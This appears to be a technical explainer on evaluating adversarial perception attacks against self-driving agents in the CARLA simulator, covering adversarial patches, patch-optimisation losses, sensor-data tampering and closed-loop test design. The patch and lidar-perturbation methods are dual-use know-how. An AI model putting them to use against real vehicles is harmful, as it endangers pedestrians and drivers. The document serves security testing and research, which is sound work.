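# Testing Perception Attacks on Self-Driving Systems in the CARLA Simulator

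## Background: perception attacks and two ways of testing them

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes according to how its sensors and software perceive the road ahead. A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene, the sensor data or the perception data shared between vehicles that makes a driving system misperceive its surroundings. The car may then hit someone or run through a junction. Testing such attacks on public streets would be expensive and dangerous, so researchers often use simulation. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of the same name, in which a program drives a virtual car through city streets among other vehicles and pedestrians. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the simulator as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms.

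### What the car perceives, and how an attacker interferes

Waymo (2024), an American operator of driverless taxis, lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and a set of external microphones on its sixth-generation system. Waymo (2026) explains what each type detects. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, which the car uses to identify the colour of a traffic light and the meaning of a road sign. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of nearby surfaces, known as a point cloud, even in the dark. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects through rain and snow, and the microphones can often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The sensors overlap by design, so that lidar and radar can cover for a camera with a limited view, but the overlap is incomplete. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole at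 the corner, but the car relies largely on its cameras to read the word on the plate, which is probably one reason why researchers studying attacks have focused so much on road signs.

Software turns these measurements into a description of the scene. For camera images, this software is usually an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign", "person") and a confidence score. The system discards any box whose score falls below a threshold.

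Suppose someone sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign. Human drivers still recognise the sign, but the detector's score for "stop sign" drops below the threshold, and the sign disappears from the list. Researchers call this an adversarial patch, a printed or rendered pattern optimised so that a vision model misreads the image containing it. To optimise the patch, the attacker's program pastes a candidate pattern onto pictures of the sign, reads the detector's score, shifts the colours slightly to lower that score, and repeats. A moving car photographs the sign from many distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern that worked in only one view would fool the car for just a fraction of a second. The program therefore averages over a range of such views, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

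Attackers may have goals other than making an object disappear. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that is not there. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and one that detects a phantom stop sign may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind. In a misclassification attack, the system still finds the object but gives it the wrong label, such as the wrong speed limit. Misclassifying a sign can have the same effect as hiding it. If the detector labels a stop sign as a kite, the software that plans the car's path receives no stop sign.

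Attackers can use more than stickers. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, also lists objects with altered shapes, lasers that inject false points into lidar data, and sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser.

The attacker's knowledge of the system makes a large difference, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it as one of the properties for classifying attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the model's internals, and can therefore compute which change of colour lowers the detector's score. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and usually relies on transfer, which means optimising the pattern against a publicly available model and hoping that it also works on the unknown one. Shen and colleagues use a gray-box class for cases in between, such as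 an attacker who can read the model's confidence scores but not its weights. Two-thirds of the attacks in their survey were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box.

That balance favours the attacker, because makers of commercial cars do not normally publish their models. Attacks can transfer to commercial cars, but not reliably. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that black-box signs consistently fooled a commercial system's sign recognition in real driving. But when Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, 28 of their 30 test combinations had no effect.

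### Modular pipelines, end-to-end models and end-to-end tests

The effect of a misreading depends on how the rest of the software is organised. The driving agent is the whole program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake, including its models, rules and controllers. In a modular pipeline, the agent consists of separate stages. Detection finds objects in each camera frame, tracking links the detections across frames, prediction estimates where moving objects will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering and pedal commands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a simple agent of this type for their first CARLA experiments. One neural network labelled every pixel with a class such as road, lane marking or moving object, and another estimated whether the car was at an intersection. A rule-based planner switched between five states, including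 one that stopped the car for a hazard, and a standard feedback controller operated the steering and pedals.

An end-to-end driving model is a learned model that maps sensor data directly to a path or to control commands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two for comparison, one on about 14 hours of human driving and the other by trial and error with rewards. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many recent models still keep internal representations of lanes, objects and free space, but train them to serve the final plan. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry used end-to-end designs only for demonstrations. Research has since moved strongly towards them, partly because errors in a modular pipeline propagate from one stage to the next (*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, 2026).

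This difference affects what a tester can measure. With a modular pipeline, the tester can check whether the stop sign is in the detector's list of objects. If an end-to-end model has no such list, the tester has to judge the attack by how far it shifts the path or the braking command.

"End-to-end" also describes a kind of test, one that covers the whole chain from sensor input to vehicle motion. A modular pipeline can undergo an end-to-end test, as can a learned model. Researchers can also evaluate an end-to-end driving model without moving any vehicle, by comparing the paths it proposes with the path a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues list evidence of this kind for several well-known models.

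### One stop sign in an open loop and in a closed loop

Comparison with a recording is an example of an open-loop test, in which the system runs on recorded data and its outputs do not change later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. Tests also differ in what they measure. A component-level result describes one model's outputs, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses an object, while a system-level result describes the vehicle's behaviour, such as collisions or stop-line violations. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level failure as any behaviour that departs from the system's functional or safety requirements, which is broad enough to include a needless emergency stop.

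An invented example shows how far the two kinds of result can diverge. A car approaches a stop sign with a patch on it at a steady 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), and its camera takes ten frames a second. The stop line is level with the sign. Without the patch, the detector would find the sign from 40 metres away until it left the camera's view at 4 metres. With the patch, the detector misses the sign until the car is 20 metres away.

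In the open-loop version, a researcher films the approach to the sign and runs the detector on the film. There are about 27 frames between 40 and 4 metres, and the detector misses the sign in the first 15. The per-frame attack success rate, the share of camera frames in which the attacked model gives the output the attacker wants, is therefore about 56%. The test ends there. A person was driving the car during filming, so the detector's output could not affect whether the car slowed down or what the next frame showed.

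In the closed-loop version, the same detector is part of a driving agent. The car continues at 30 mph until it is 20 metres from the sign, when the detector detects the sign and the planner triggers a stop. As the car slows, the camera takes more frames per metre than the film contains, which gives the detector extra chances to detect the sign at close range. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a braking distance of around 15 metres at 30 mph for its simulated car. With that braking distance, the car in the example stops with up to 5 metres to spare if the software reacts within about 0.37 seconds, so the system-level result is no violation. If the patch had worked until the car was 14 metres from the sign, the per-frame rate would have risen only to about 70%, but the car would have crossed the line.

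Published tests have had mixed results. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adversarial textures on a stop sign delayed a car's automatic braking in CARLA, and the car passed the sign. Using a different simulator, SVL, Wang and colleagues reproduced attacks with component-level success rates of up to 71% but recorded no stop-line violations at 25 to 35 mph.

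For years, most researchers tested attacks only at the component level. Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the works in their survey included any system-level evaluation. For camera object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%. In the neighbouring field of drone security, every attack they counted had been evaluated at the system level. The likely reason for the gap is that system-level tests take more effort, since they need a complete driving agent and either a car or a simulator, while a component-level test needs a model and some pictures.

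Open-loop tests need little computing, are easy to reproduce and are good at isolating one part of the system. *DriveE2E* (2025) scored five end-to-end driving models both ways and found the two sets of scores somewhat related, but still concluded that closed-loop evaluation "remains essential". The main limitation, according to Guan and colleagues, is that an open-loop test cannot measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. This matters for attacks because a car that misses a sign in one frame usually gets another chance to detect it. Guan and colleagues also note problems with closed-loop simulation, including differences between simulated and real scenes, random variation between runs and heavy computing demands.

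### Why researchers use a simulator

A few research groups have run closed-loop tests of attacks on real vehicles controlled by driving software, but most groups cannot afford to. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 per vehicle, and a group also needs a test site and a great deal of engineering time. Real-vehicle tests also endanger people, because testing most of these attacks means staging the accidents they aim to cause. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already given this reason for simulating ordinary driving tests, with the example of a child who runs onto the road in front of the car.

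Control over conditions is a less dramatic advantage of simulation but arguably just as important for research. Shen and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of five speeds, three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. On a real road, they would have had to wait for some of these conditions, such as rain at sunrise. A simulator also lets researchers repeat a scenario with the patch removed. This repeat, called a benign run, shows whether the car would have stopped without the attack. If there is no benign run, a missed stop line proves little about the attack.

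Simulation is less realistic than testing with real vehicles. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, real vehicles score higher on fidelity, and simulation scores higher on affordability, safety, flexibility, efficiency and reproducibility. Researchers call the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the road the reality gap.

*Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), from a group at Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, was an early proposal to use CARLA for attack research. The group set out to evaluate evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a trained model and leave its training alone. It had already developed ShapeShifter, a method for producing stop signs that a common detector mistakes for other objects, and had made a T-shirt that led the detector to label its wearer a bird with 98% confidence. Designing these objects was slow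 because the researchers had to create each pattern on a computer, print it and test it in the real world, often several times. Using CARLA could shorten this process. When the researchers transferred the T-shirt pattern to a CARLA pedestrian, the detector again detected a bird, though only from a limited set of camera positions. They then created a new pattern in the simulator that covered the full T-shirt and worked from different positions and at a greater distance.

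The proposal addresses the obvious objection that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over. Cornelius and colleagues concede that easier means exist, but reply that one should not underestimate how far attackers will go. This answer is rather weak, and a better one might have been that a sign with an odd pattern on it may stay up for weeks because passers-by are less likely to notice it than a fallen sign.

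Their argument about defence is stronger. Defences at the time concentrated on making a single model harder to fool, and the researchers criticise them for neglecting "the system as a whole". To illustrate this, they had an off-the-shelf detector find a stop sign from depth images alone. A printed pattern changes a sign's colours but not its outline, so an attacker facing such a system would also have to alter the sign's shape. The demonstration probably makes the defence look more effective than it would be on a real car, because the depth images that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe contain exact distances from the simulator, and no real car's sensors are that accurate. The results in the proposal are also limited to the detector's labels and confidence scores, and don't show how a car drove under attack.

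## How CARLA runs a closed-loop driving test

To test an attack in a closed loop, a tester has to connect a complete driving agent to the simulator. CARLA's *Foundations* describes a server program that runs the simulated world and a client program that asks the server for information or for changes to the world. In an attack test, the client side includes the driving agent and the code that starts the run and records what happens. The two sides can run on the same computer or communicate over a network.

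### One step of the simulation

Simulated time advances in steps, and a common choice is a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, or 20 steps per simulated second (20 Hz). Each step goes as follows:

1. The client sends the server a "tick", a short message that it is ready for the next step.
2. The server moves the world forward by 0.05 seconds. It applies the latest steering, throttle and brake values to the physics of the car, and it updates the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the traffic lights.
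3. The server computes what each sensor on the car would measure at that moment, including the camera images.
4. The client collects these measurements and passes them to the agent with a timestamp.
5. The agent runs its models, rules and controllers and returns new steering, throttle and brake values, which take effect at the next tick.

CARLA's physics simulation needs shorter time steps than its cameras do. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server can by default divide a step into up to ten substeps of at most 0.01 seconds, so a 0.05-second step needs five. The developers found in their measurements that a vehicle's simulated speed began to deviate when the substeps were longer than 0.01 seconds. With the default settings, a tester who chooses a step longer than 0.1 seconds to save computing time may therefore get the wrong braking distances, which would spoil a test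 of whether a car stops at a line.

This description assumes synchronous mode, in which the server waits for the client's tick before each step. By default, CARLA uses asynchronous mode, in which the server runs as fast as it can and handles the client's requests whenever they arrive. Asynchronous mode is convenient for placing cars on a map but risky for testing an agent. Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late because the graphics card has to render them, and according to CARLA's documentation, a user cannot know without synchrony whether data from several sensors belong to the same moment. An agent might then combine a new lidar scan with an old image, and a tester could easily mistake the resulting error for the effect of an attack.

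*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra et al., 2026) tested camera attacks in synchronous mode at 20 Hz, where the simulator waits for the agent's response before it computes the next step. Repeating a run exactly requires synchronous mode with a fixed step, among other conditions.

### What synchronous mode hides

Because the server waits, the agent can take any amount of time to compute a command. In the earlier stop-sign example, the software had about 0.37 seconds to react once the car was 20 metres from the patched sign. If the software takes half a second to process an image, the car travels another 6.7 metres before it starts braking, and it crosses the line. In synchronous mode, the simulation pauses during that half-second, so the same software stops the car in time.

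Driving scores therefore don't fall when an agent computes slowly. The Leaderboard, CARLA's public benchmark for driving agents, ends a run if the client and the server cannot communicate for 60 seconds, but this rule catches crashed programs, not slow ones. The results file records both a route's simulated duration and the computer's running time. In the sample file in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, 85.55 seconds of simulated driving took about 21 seconds to compute.

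A synchronous run leaves out the effects of processing delays, so it can underestimate the harm from an attack and overestimate the benefit of a defence. One of the attacks that Sahu and colleagues test fills camera images with ghost objects. If these objects also slowed the agent down, a synchronous run would show the effect of the objects but not of the delay. Similarly, a defensive filter that needs a full second to clean each image would score as well as one that needs a hundredth of a second. Sahu and colleagues present computational efficiency as one of the advantages of their attack detector, but a driving score from a synchronous run cannot confirm it, so researchers have to report processing times separately.

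Asynchronous mode would bring the delay back, but the result would then depend on the speed of the tester's computer, which would make the run hard to repeat. A better option is probably to stay in synchronous mode and delay every command by a fixed number of steps. Ten steps would represent half a second.

### What the tester sets

The tester sets up most of a test before the first tick, starting with the map, which CARLA calls a town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agents in one of the two towns in the 2017 version and tested them in both. The agents drove much worse through traffic in the unfamiliar town. If an attack test uses a town that the agent has never seen, the tester may therefore blame the patch for mistakes the agent would have made without it.

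In the Leaderboard, a route file contains each route's start and end points, weather and scripted hazards. The weather settings cover rain, fog, sunset and night. A component called the Traffic Manager can drive the surrounding vehicles, and the client can add pedestrians of various models. The scripted hazards, or scenarios, are traffic situations such as a lane merge or an approaching emergency vehicle. A companion program, Scenario Runner, starts them during the drive. To test whether a patched stop sign causes a collision, a tester needs a scenario in which another car crosses the junction at the right moment, because running the sign on an empty road causes only a traffic violation.

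The tester also places the sensors. The sample code in CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* puts a camera 1.6 metres above the ground, with a 300 by 200 pixel image and a 100-degree field of view. With this camera, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is less than 5 pixels across at 20 metres and about 19 pixels across at 5 metres. At 5 pixels, the fine pattern of a patch is lost, but the detector would also struggle to find a clean sign. A result for one camera may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model.

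CARLA can record a run and replay it, with every recorded vehicle following its original path. Replay is useful for viewing an accident from another angle, but it is not a closed-loop test.

### The Leaderboard interface and the anatomy of its agents

The Leaderboard standardises how an agent connects to the simulator. An agent is a Python class with a few required functions. One declares the sensors, and another, run_step, receives the sensor data once per step and returns the steering, throttle and brake values. Agents that use ROS, a widely used set of communication tools for robots, exchange messages instead, but by default the Leaderboard still waits for a command with the current timestamp.

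The agent also receives its route, as a list of points with instructions such as "turn left at the intersection". The points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent has to follow the lane between them on its own. On the SENSORS track it may use cameras, lidar, radar, a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The MAP track adds a detailed road map. On both tracks, CARLA bans teams whose agents read privileged data from the simulator, such as the true positions of other cars. The ban makes the agents suitable for attack research, because a patch could not fool an agent that read stop sign positions directly from the server.

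*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open-source agents from the Leaderboard. All nine use colour cameras, and three also use lidar. Early agents tended to predict control commands directly from images, while later ones mostly predict waypoints, the next few points the car should pass through. Six of the nine predict waypoints, including TCP, which also predicts control commands.

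Waypoints describe speed as well as direction. If the model predicts positions half a second apart and places them 3 metres from each other, it is asking for 6 metres per second. A PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative) then converts the waypoints into commands. It works from an error *e*, such as the desired speed minus the current speed, and computes a correction *u* at each step:

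*u* = *K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (sum of past errors) + *K*d × (change in *e* since the last step)

The agent's designers choose the three constants *K*. The *K*ₚ term responds to the present error, the *K*ᵢ term corrects an error that persists, and the *K*d term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. A patch that shifts the waypoints affects the steering only through this calculation.

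Some agents also have rules that override the model. In two of the agents that Wong and colleagues studied, NEAT and TCP, the software compares the direction of the predicted waypoints with the direction of the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the GPS point. A printed patch cannot change a GPS reading, so such a rule may prevent a patch from steering the car off its route. However, Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

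The interface does not require a learned model of this kind. *Kyber-E2E*, which won the map track of the 2023 challenge, is a modular pipeline despite its name. Its designers at Huawei describe it in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues). Attack researchers can therefore test both kinds of agent on the same routes, although the nine open-source agents listed by Wong and colleagues are easier to obtain.

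### Versions of CARLA and the Leaderboard

Two studies that both "use CARLA" may have used quite different software. CARLA has published more than 20 releases since March 2018, and these matter most for comparing attack studies:

| Version | Released | Relevance for attack studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | March 2018 | Early line for training agents on camera images; the developers redesigned the interface for 0.9 |
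| 0.9.10 | September 2020 | Leaderboard 1.0 runs on its update, 0.9.10.1 |
| 0.9.15 | November 2023 | Adds Towns 13 and 15; Bench2Drive uses it |
| 0.10.0 | December 2024 | First release on Unreal Engine 5, with much of the older content missing |
| 0.9.16 | September 2025 | Stays on Unreal Engine 4.26; adds left-hand traffic, a direct ROS 2 connection and neural rendering |
| 1.0 | 2026 | Current release, on Unreal Engine 5.8 |

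Wong and colleagues point out that several earlier attacks on driving models used a model developed for CARLA 0.8, and that later agents combine their models with controllers and GPS rules. This difference alone makes results from the two generations hard to compare.

Smaller updates also affect what a study can do. Full physics determinism in synchronous mode arrived only in August 2021, as corkyw10 (2021) announced in *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, so studies on 0.9.10 lacked it. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) added a function for changing object textures during a run, a convenient way to place a patch. Wong and colleagues name 0.9.10 as their version but also describe streaming patches through the texture interface. They may have used a newer or modified build, which anyone repeating the study would need to check.

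CARLA renders its images with Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Moving to Unreal Engine 5 improved the images but initially removed much of what attack researchers need. In *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, CARLA team member MattRoweEAIF (2024) reports that the release had only two maps, one of them a mine, and that the weather was fixed to daylight. The texture function worked only for objects with a "blueprint", a template from which a client can create an object, so it probably excluded many fixed parts of the town. The team therefore continued the older Unreal Engine 4.26 line alongside the new one, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes version 0.9.16 as a major upgrade of that line. Version 0.9.16 includes optional neural rendering that can change the style of the images, so a study that uses it needs to say so and give the version number.

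CARLA 1.0 is now available for download, and its listed user controls again include weather. Published attack studies have been slower to adopt new versions. Sahu and colleagues still used 0.9.10.1 in 2026, most likely because the agents they wanted to attack had been built for Leaderboard 1.0. PCLA, a tool from Tehrani et al. (2025), runs published agents without the Leaderboard code and on newer versions of CARLA. However, an agent trained on images from an older version may drive worse on a newer one, so testers should first check how it drives without an attack.

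The Leaderboard has changed as much as the simulator. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 1.0*, version 1.0 has ten types of scenario and allows up to four cameras and one lidar. Its public routes average about 2.3 kilometres. Version 2.0 added 39 new scenarios, which are too difficult for CARLA's built-in driving programs, so the developers provide recordings of people driving through them as training material. The current version, 2.1, dates from March 2025 and runs on CARLA 0.9.14 with some features of 0.9.15. It allows up to eight cameras and two lidars, and its public routes average about 9.5 kilometres. It keeps the routes and scenarios of 2.0 but changes the penalty for infractions, and CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two.

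On long, difficult routes, an agent may collide several times even without a patch, so a tester learns very little from one more collision with the patch. Bench2Drive, a test suite from 2024, instead uses 220 short routes with one scenario each. Each of the 44 scenario types appears on five routes, in different places and weather, so a tester can see which situations an agent handles reliably and place the attack there. However, a short route ends soon after its scenario, so the test may miss errors that build up over a longer drive.

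In 2025 the Leaderboard also moved to EvalAI, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Wong and colleagues report that the earlier performance records were removed during the move. They had selected their agents from the best submissions of 2019 to 2023, and readers can no longer check that ranking on the official site. The yearly challenge did not take place in 2025, but CARLA encourages people to keep running the Leaderboard on their own computers. Losing the records is inconvenient for attack research but does not prevent it, because the official scores came from secret routes and an attack study needs benign runs on its own routes anyway.

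### SVL, AWSIM and Apollo-based set-ups

CARLA's main advantage over other simulators is its supply of ready-made agents. Wong and colleagues chose it because few open-source models exist for the alternatives, so they would have had to design their own agents. The alternatives are mainly useful for testing a full modular pipeline of the kind used in real vehicles. The two best-known open-source pipelines are Autoware and Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu started.

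LG's SVL simulator, which Wang and colleagues used for their stop-sign tests, could run both, but LG stopped developing it in January 2022. Existing installations may still work, but SVL is a poor choice for a new study, and results from it are becoming harder to reproduce.

The Japanese company TIER IV made the AWSIM simulator for Autoware, and it appears to be still under development. In *A Security Evaluation Framework for V2X Communication in Autonomous Driving System*, Hirai, Tanaka and colleagues built a platform on AWSIM and Autoware to test attacks on the messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. The combination suits researchers who want to follow an error through every stage of a realistic pipeline. It takes more work than downloading a Leaderboard agent, because Autoware needs a matching map, calibrated sensors and many separate programs running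 together. It is also less useful for comparing many agents, since AWSIM was made only for Autoware.

Apollo can run with CARLA through a bridge, a program that translates messages between the two. The company Guardstrike released one in November 2022, but Baidu has continued to develop Apollo since then, so a tester has to find versions of Apollo, the bridge and CARLA that still work together. CARLA's current documentation lists only Autoware and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super as complete driving systems that CARLA supports in closed loop. Autoware is therefore probably the safer choice for a new test of a full modular pipeline, with either AWSIM or CARLA as the simulator.

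## Where an attack enters the simulation

Once a driving agent works normally in CARLA, the tester must decide where to insert the attack. Data pass from the simulated street to the sensors, then to the agent's perception model, and then to the rest of the agent's software, and the tester can change the data at any of these stages. If the car uses data from other vehicles, the tester can also change those messages. Each change may take only a few lines of code in a simulator, but real attackers would need very different capabilities to make them. Anyone with access to a large printer can put a poster next to a road, but an attacker needs access to the data inside the car to add noise to every camera frame.

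Shen and colleagues sort attacks by the access each one needs. Physical-world attacks change the surroundings, sensor attacks exploit a sensor's properties to make it produce wrong measurements, and cyber-layer attacks need access to the car's software or to the place where engineers develop it. In their 2022 survey, 63.0% of attacks changed the surroundings, 27.8% targeted a sensor and 11.1% were cyber-layer attacks. Attacks with the same access can enter a simulation at different points. For example, malware inside a car could change either a camera image or a list of detected objects.

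### Objects and textures in the simulated world

An attack on the scene models an attacker who can alter places the car will pass but cannot touch the car. Most of these attacks change how an object looks. Shen and colleagues list patterns on stop signs, road surfaces, vehicles, clothes and billboards. Other attacks change the shape of an object, such as a traffic cone or a rock, or put an ordinary object in an unusual position. In one case, a drone held up a board so that a lidar detector missed the vehicle in front.

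To attack a perception system in CARLA, a tester usually changes an object's texture, the image that gives its surface its colours. When CARLA's developers introduced run-time texture changes, they named adversarial attacks as one use. CARLA's *Change textures through the API* demonstrates the procedure on an apartment building. The user exports the building's existing texture, edits it in an image program, and has the client apply the new version to the building by name while the simulation runs. Starting from the existing file helps because one texture may cover several sides of an object, and a patch has to be in the right part of the file to appear on the right wall. CARLA's *Tutorials* page for the Unreal Engine 5 versions still lists the function.

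A new texture does not affect the simulated lidar, because the object's shape stays the same. The simulator also displays the pattern exactly as the file specifies it. A real attacker has to print the pattern, carry it to the site and mount it flat. Rain or dirt may then spoil it, or the road authority may remove it, before the target car arrives. Tests in CARLA normally leave out these difficulties.

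### Preparing a patch for a simulated scene

Creating the pattern takes much more work than inserting it. Wong and colleagues prepared patches for three Leaderboard agents to make the car either stop or leave its lane. They assume the attacker knows the weights of the model that processes the camera images, perhaps because the model is public, but doesn't know the agent's other sensors, controllers or rules. The attacker can put a printed patch on a road, sign or building but cannot change it afterwards. The patch can be conspicuous because the researchers assume nobody in the car is watching the road.

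To prepare, the researchers first drove each agent through the chosen location in CARLA without a patch and recorded its camera images. They made five drives along a straight road and eight through a turn, where the views varied more.

The program then pastes a candidate patch into every recorded image at the correct size and angle. It calculates where the patch's four corners lie relative to the camera from the patch's position and dimensions, then uses the camera's position, direction and optics to find where they appear in the image. It stretches the patch to fit between these points. The calculation is differentiable, so the program can compute how each colour in the patch affects the model's output.

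A pasted patch still looks too clean, because the simulated camera blurs distant objects and the simulator's rendering shifts their colours. The researchers randomly varied the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 10% in either direction, and blurred it slightly so that its edges blended into the background. A patch optimised without the lighting and colour adjustments failed to stop one of the agents, while the adjusted patch succeeded.

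The optimiser then looks for the patch *p* that minimises

Σₓ *α* · *A*(*M*(*x* + *p*)) + *β* · NPS(*p*) + *γ* · TV(*p*) + *η* · SAL(*p*)

Here *x* is one of the recorded images, *x* + *p* is the same image with the patch pasted in, and *M* is the driving model. The sum runs over all the images, so a patch scores well only if it works from many points along the approach. The four Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose.

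*A* is the attack loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. For a stopping attack on a model that predicts control commands, it is 1 minus the braking value, which is zero at full braking. If the model predicts waypoints, the loss is the sum of the squared distances between the waypoints and the car. It is smallest when every waypoint is at the car's current position, which instructs the car to stay there. For a steering attack, the loss combines the squared differences from a target speed and a target steering angle.

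The other terms depend only on the patch. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the patch contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches, which survive blur and distance better than finely speckled ones. SAL, or saliency, is a kind of term that normally discourages patterns that stand out, which is a slightly odd choice for an attacker who does not need to hide the patch. The researchers gave the terms weights of 2, 3, 15 and 250, but the terms are on different scales, so the weights do not show which term mattered most.

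The optimiser repeated this process for 500 rounds. The finished patches were coarse mosaics of 12 to 18 pixels a side. Wong and colleagues give their size in the simulated street as 4 m² for stopping and 6 m² for steering, with two patches for each steering attack. Even on the smallest reading of these figures, a patch is 2 metres wide, the size of a large mat, and each of its squares is more than 12 centimetres wide. A real attacker could print one, but laying it on a busy road without anyone removing it would be harder.

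Steering attacks posed an extra difficulty because the recorded images come from normal drives. Once a patch begins to turn the car, the camera sees the patch from angles that the recordings may not contain. The researchers therefore optimised for the first part of the approach and gradually added later images. As a result, the patch works most reliably in the early frames, when the car should begin to leave its normal path.

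In daytime scenes, CARLA's lighting bleached the patch's colours, so the camera no longer captured the pattern the optimiser had produced. The researchers tried to model how each colour would look under CARLA's lights, but eventually switched off the lighting effects for the patch. They set its material to "Unlit" and made it emit its own colours, like a screen.

This makes the test less realistic, probably in the attacker's favour. A printed sheet looks darker in the shade and paler in direct sun, and it may reflect glare into the camera, while the unlit patch keeps nearly the same colours all day. The test therefore cannot show whether the attack still works when the light changes, for example from noon to sunset. A success with an unlit patch shows that an attacker who got the colours right could mislead the agent, but not how hard it is to get them right with ink on paper.

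The method also requires more knowledge than its stated assumptions suggest. The projection uses the position and optics of the car's cameras, and the target agent itself collected the approach images. An attacker could probably get similar information by driving a car of the same model through the junction. Even so, rehearsing the attack at the exact location with the same car is close to the best case for the attacker.

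### Sensor data on its way to the agent

A tester can leave the street unchanged, let CARLA produce normal images, lidar scans and GPS positions, and alter them before the agent receives them. This suits attacks that no texture can represent, such as interference with the sensor itself, and it is easy to program because an image is an array of numbers.

Sahu and colleagues altered camera images to simulate three attacks that would require different kinds of attacker. One blurs the images, to simulate an attacker who uses sound waves to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips like those that appear when electromagnetic interference reaches the circuits between image capture and processing. For both, the attacker needs suitable equipment near the car but no access to its software. The third adds ghost objects by changing each pixel's colour values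 by at most 4 or 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A loudspeaker or an antenna could hardly control individual pixels so precisely, so this attacker needs to be able to rewrite the images inside the car.

All three attacks assume that the attacker cannot query the driving model or read its weights. This is reasonable for someone standing at the roadside with a loudspeaker, but less so for the ghost-object attack, because someone who can rewrite camera images inside a car may also be able to copy the model or interfere with the brakes directly. The ghost-object test still shows how sensitive an agent is to such images, but it shouldn't count as evidence about an outside attacker.

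The tests by Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attack reaches all the car's cameras while the lidar and other sensors keep working. This isolates the agent's dependence on its cameras, but a real attacker might disturb only one camera and might lose contact as the car drives on. The researchers partly allow for this by attacking at intervals as well as continuously. In the blur attack, for example, they altered every image, every fourth image or every eleventh. At 20 steps per second, altering every eleventh image means one altered image about every 0.55 seconds. Interference from a roadside device would be less regular, probably growing stronger and then weaker as the car passed.

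A more realistic test limits the simulated attacker to what someone has achieved with real equipment. In examples given by Shen and colleagues, researchers modelled a laser attack on lidar by the number of false points the attacker can inject, and a bright-light attack by the lens flare it produces in an image. They based these models on physical experiments or earlier publications. Without such a limit, a tester can easily simulate an attack that no device could carry out. One attack in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) moves each point of a lidar scan by up to 10 centimetres, in whatever direction harms the detector most. This requires control of the digital scan and knowledge of the detector's internals.

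Synchronous mode hides the attacker's computing time just as it hides the agent's. The point-moving attack runs 40 rounds of optimisation per scan, which would have to finish within a tenth of a second if a real lidar scanned ten times a second. Testers who generate attacks during a run should therefore report the attacker's computing time too. A printed patch does not have this problem because the attacker computes it beforehand.

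### The output of the perception model

A tester can also change what the perception model returns instead of changing the sensor data. In a modular pipeline, the tester could delete "stop sign" from the detector's list or move a detected car half a metre to the left. With an end-to-end driving model, the tester can change the waypoints or commands. Wong and colleagues did this by replacing the aim angle, which is the direction of the predicted waypoints, with a constant left turn.

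Taken literally, this is an attack from inside the car. Shen and colleagues describe how a compromised program in a ROS-based system, such as Autoware or early versions of Apollo, could alter the messages between components. It could send false data directly to the prediction or planning stage, and the data would not have to match anything a sensor could detect.

Testers more often use this method as a shortcut. They assume that a patch or laser has already caused an error and examine how the rest of the agent responds. They need no optimisation or realistic images, and they can vary the length and size of the error. The method also helps show why an attack failed. When the injected left turn also failed to take the car out of its lane, Wong and colleagues could attribute this to the agents' rules rather than to weak patches.

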